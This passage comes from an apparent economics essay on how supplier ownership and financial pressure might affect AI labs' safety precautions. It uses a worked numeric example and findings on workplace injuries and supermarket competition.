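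Few of the suppliers in these studies also owned a large part of their customer, as Amazon does of Anthropic. Shareholders gain from a gamble, so a supplier that owns shares has less reason to restrain a lab than ordinary suppliers do, but more than ordinary shareholders. In the invented example with a bill of 80, the owners gained 9 from an early launch and the suppliers lost 12. A supplier owed a tenth of the bill that also held a tenth of the shares would gain 0.9 and lose 1.2, so it would still prefer the lab to wait. It would favour launching early only if its share of the company were more than a third larger than its share of the bill.

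The most important difference from AI labs is who bears the harm. These companies neglected safety or quality even though they would bear much of the loss themselves. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and shoppers avoid shops with empty shelves. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each workplace injury costs the employer about $99,000, partly because workers demand higher pay for dangerous jobs. Competition can also make companies more careful when customers can see differences in safety or quality. Matsa (2011), in *Competition and Product Quality in the Supermarket Industry*, found that shops ran out of goods about a third less often when Walmart became a competitor. Customers of an AI lab can tell when a model is unreliable, but not whether the lab skipped a test for a rare catastrophe.

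How much financial pressure would weaken precautions that mainly protect outsiders depends on why a lab takes them. The lab gains little from these precautions, so pressure might weaken them more than others. But it also has little reason to pay for them even when it is rich, so there may be less to cut. If its leaders pay for them out of conviction, as Anthropic's say they do, the spending resembles the long-term investment that companies short of cash cut first. If they do only what regulators and the public demand, a large bill would change little until those demands weakened.
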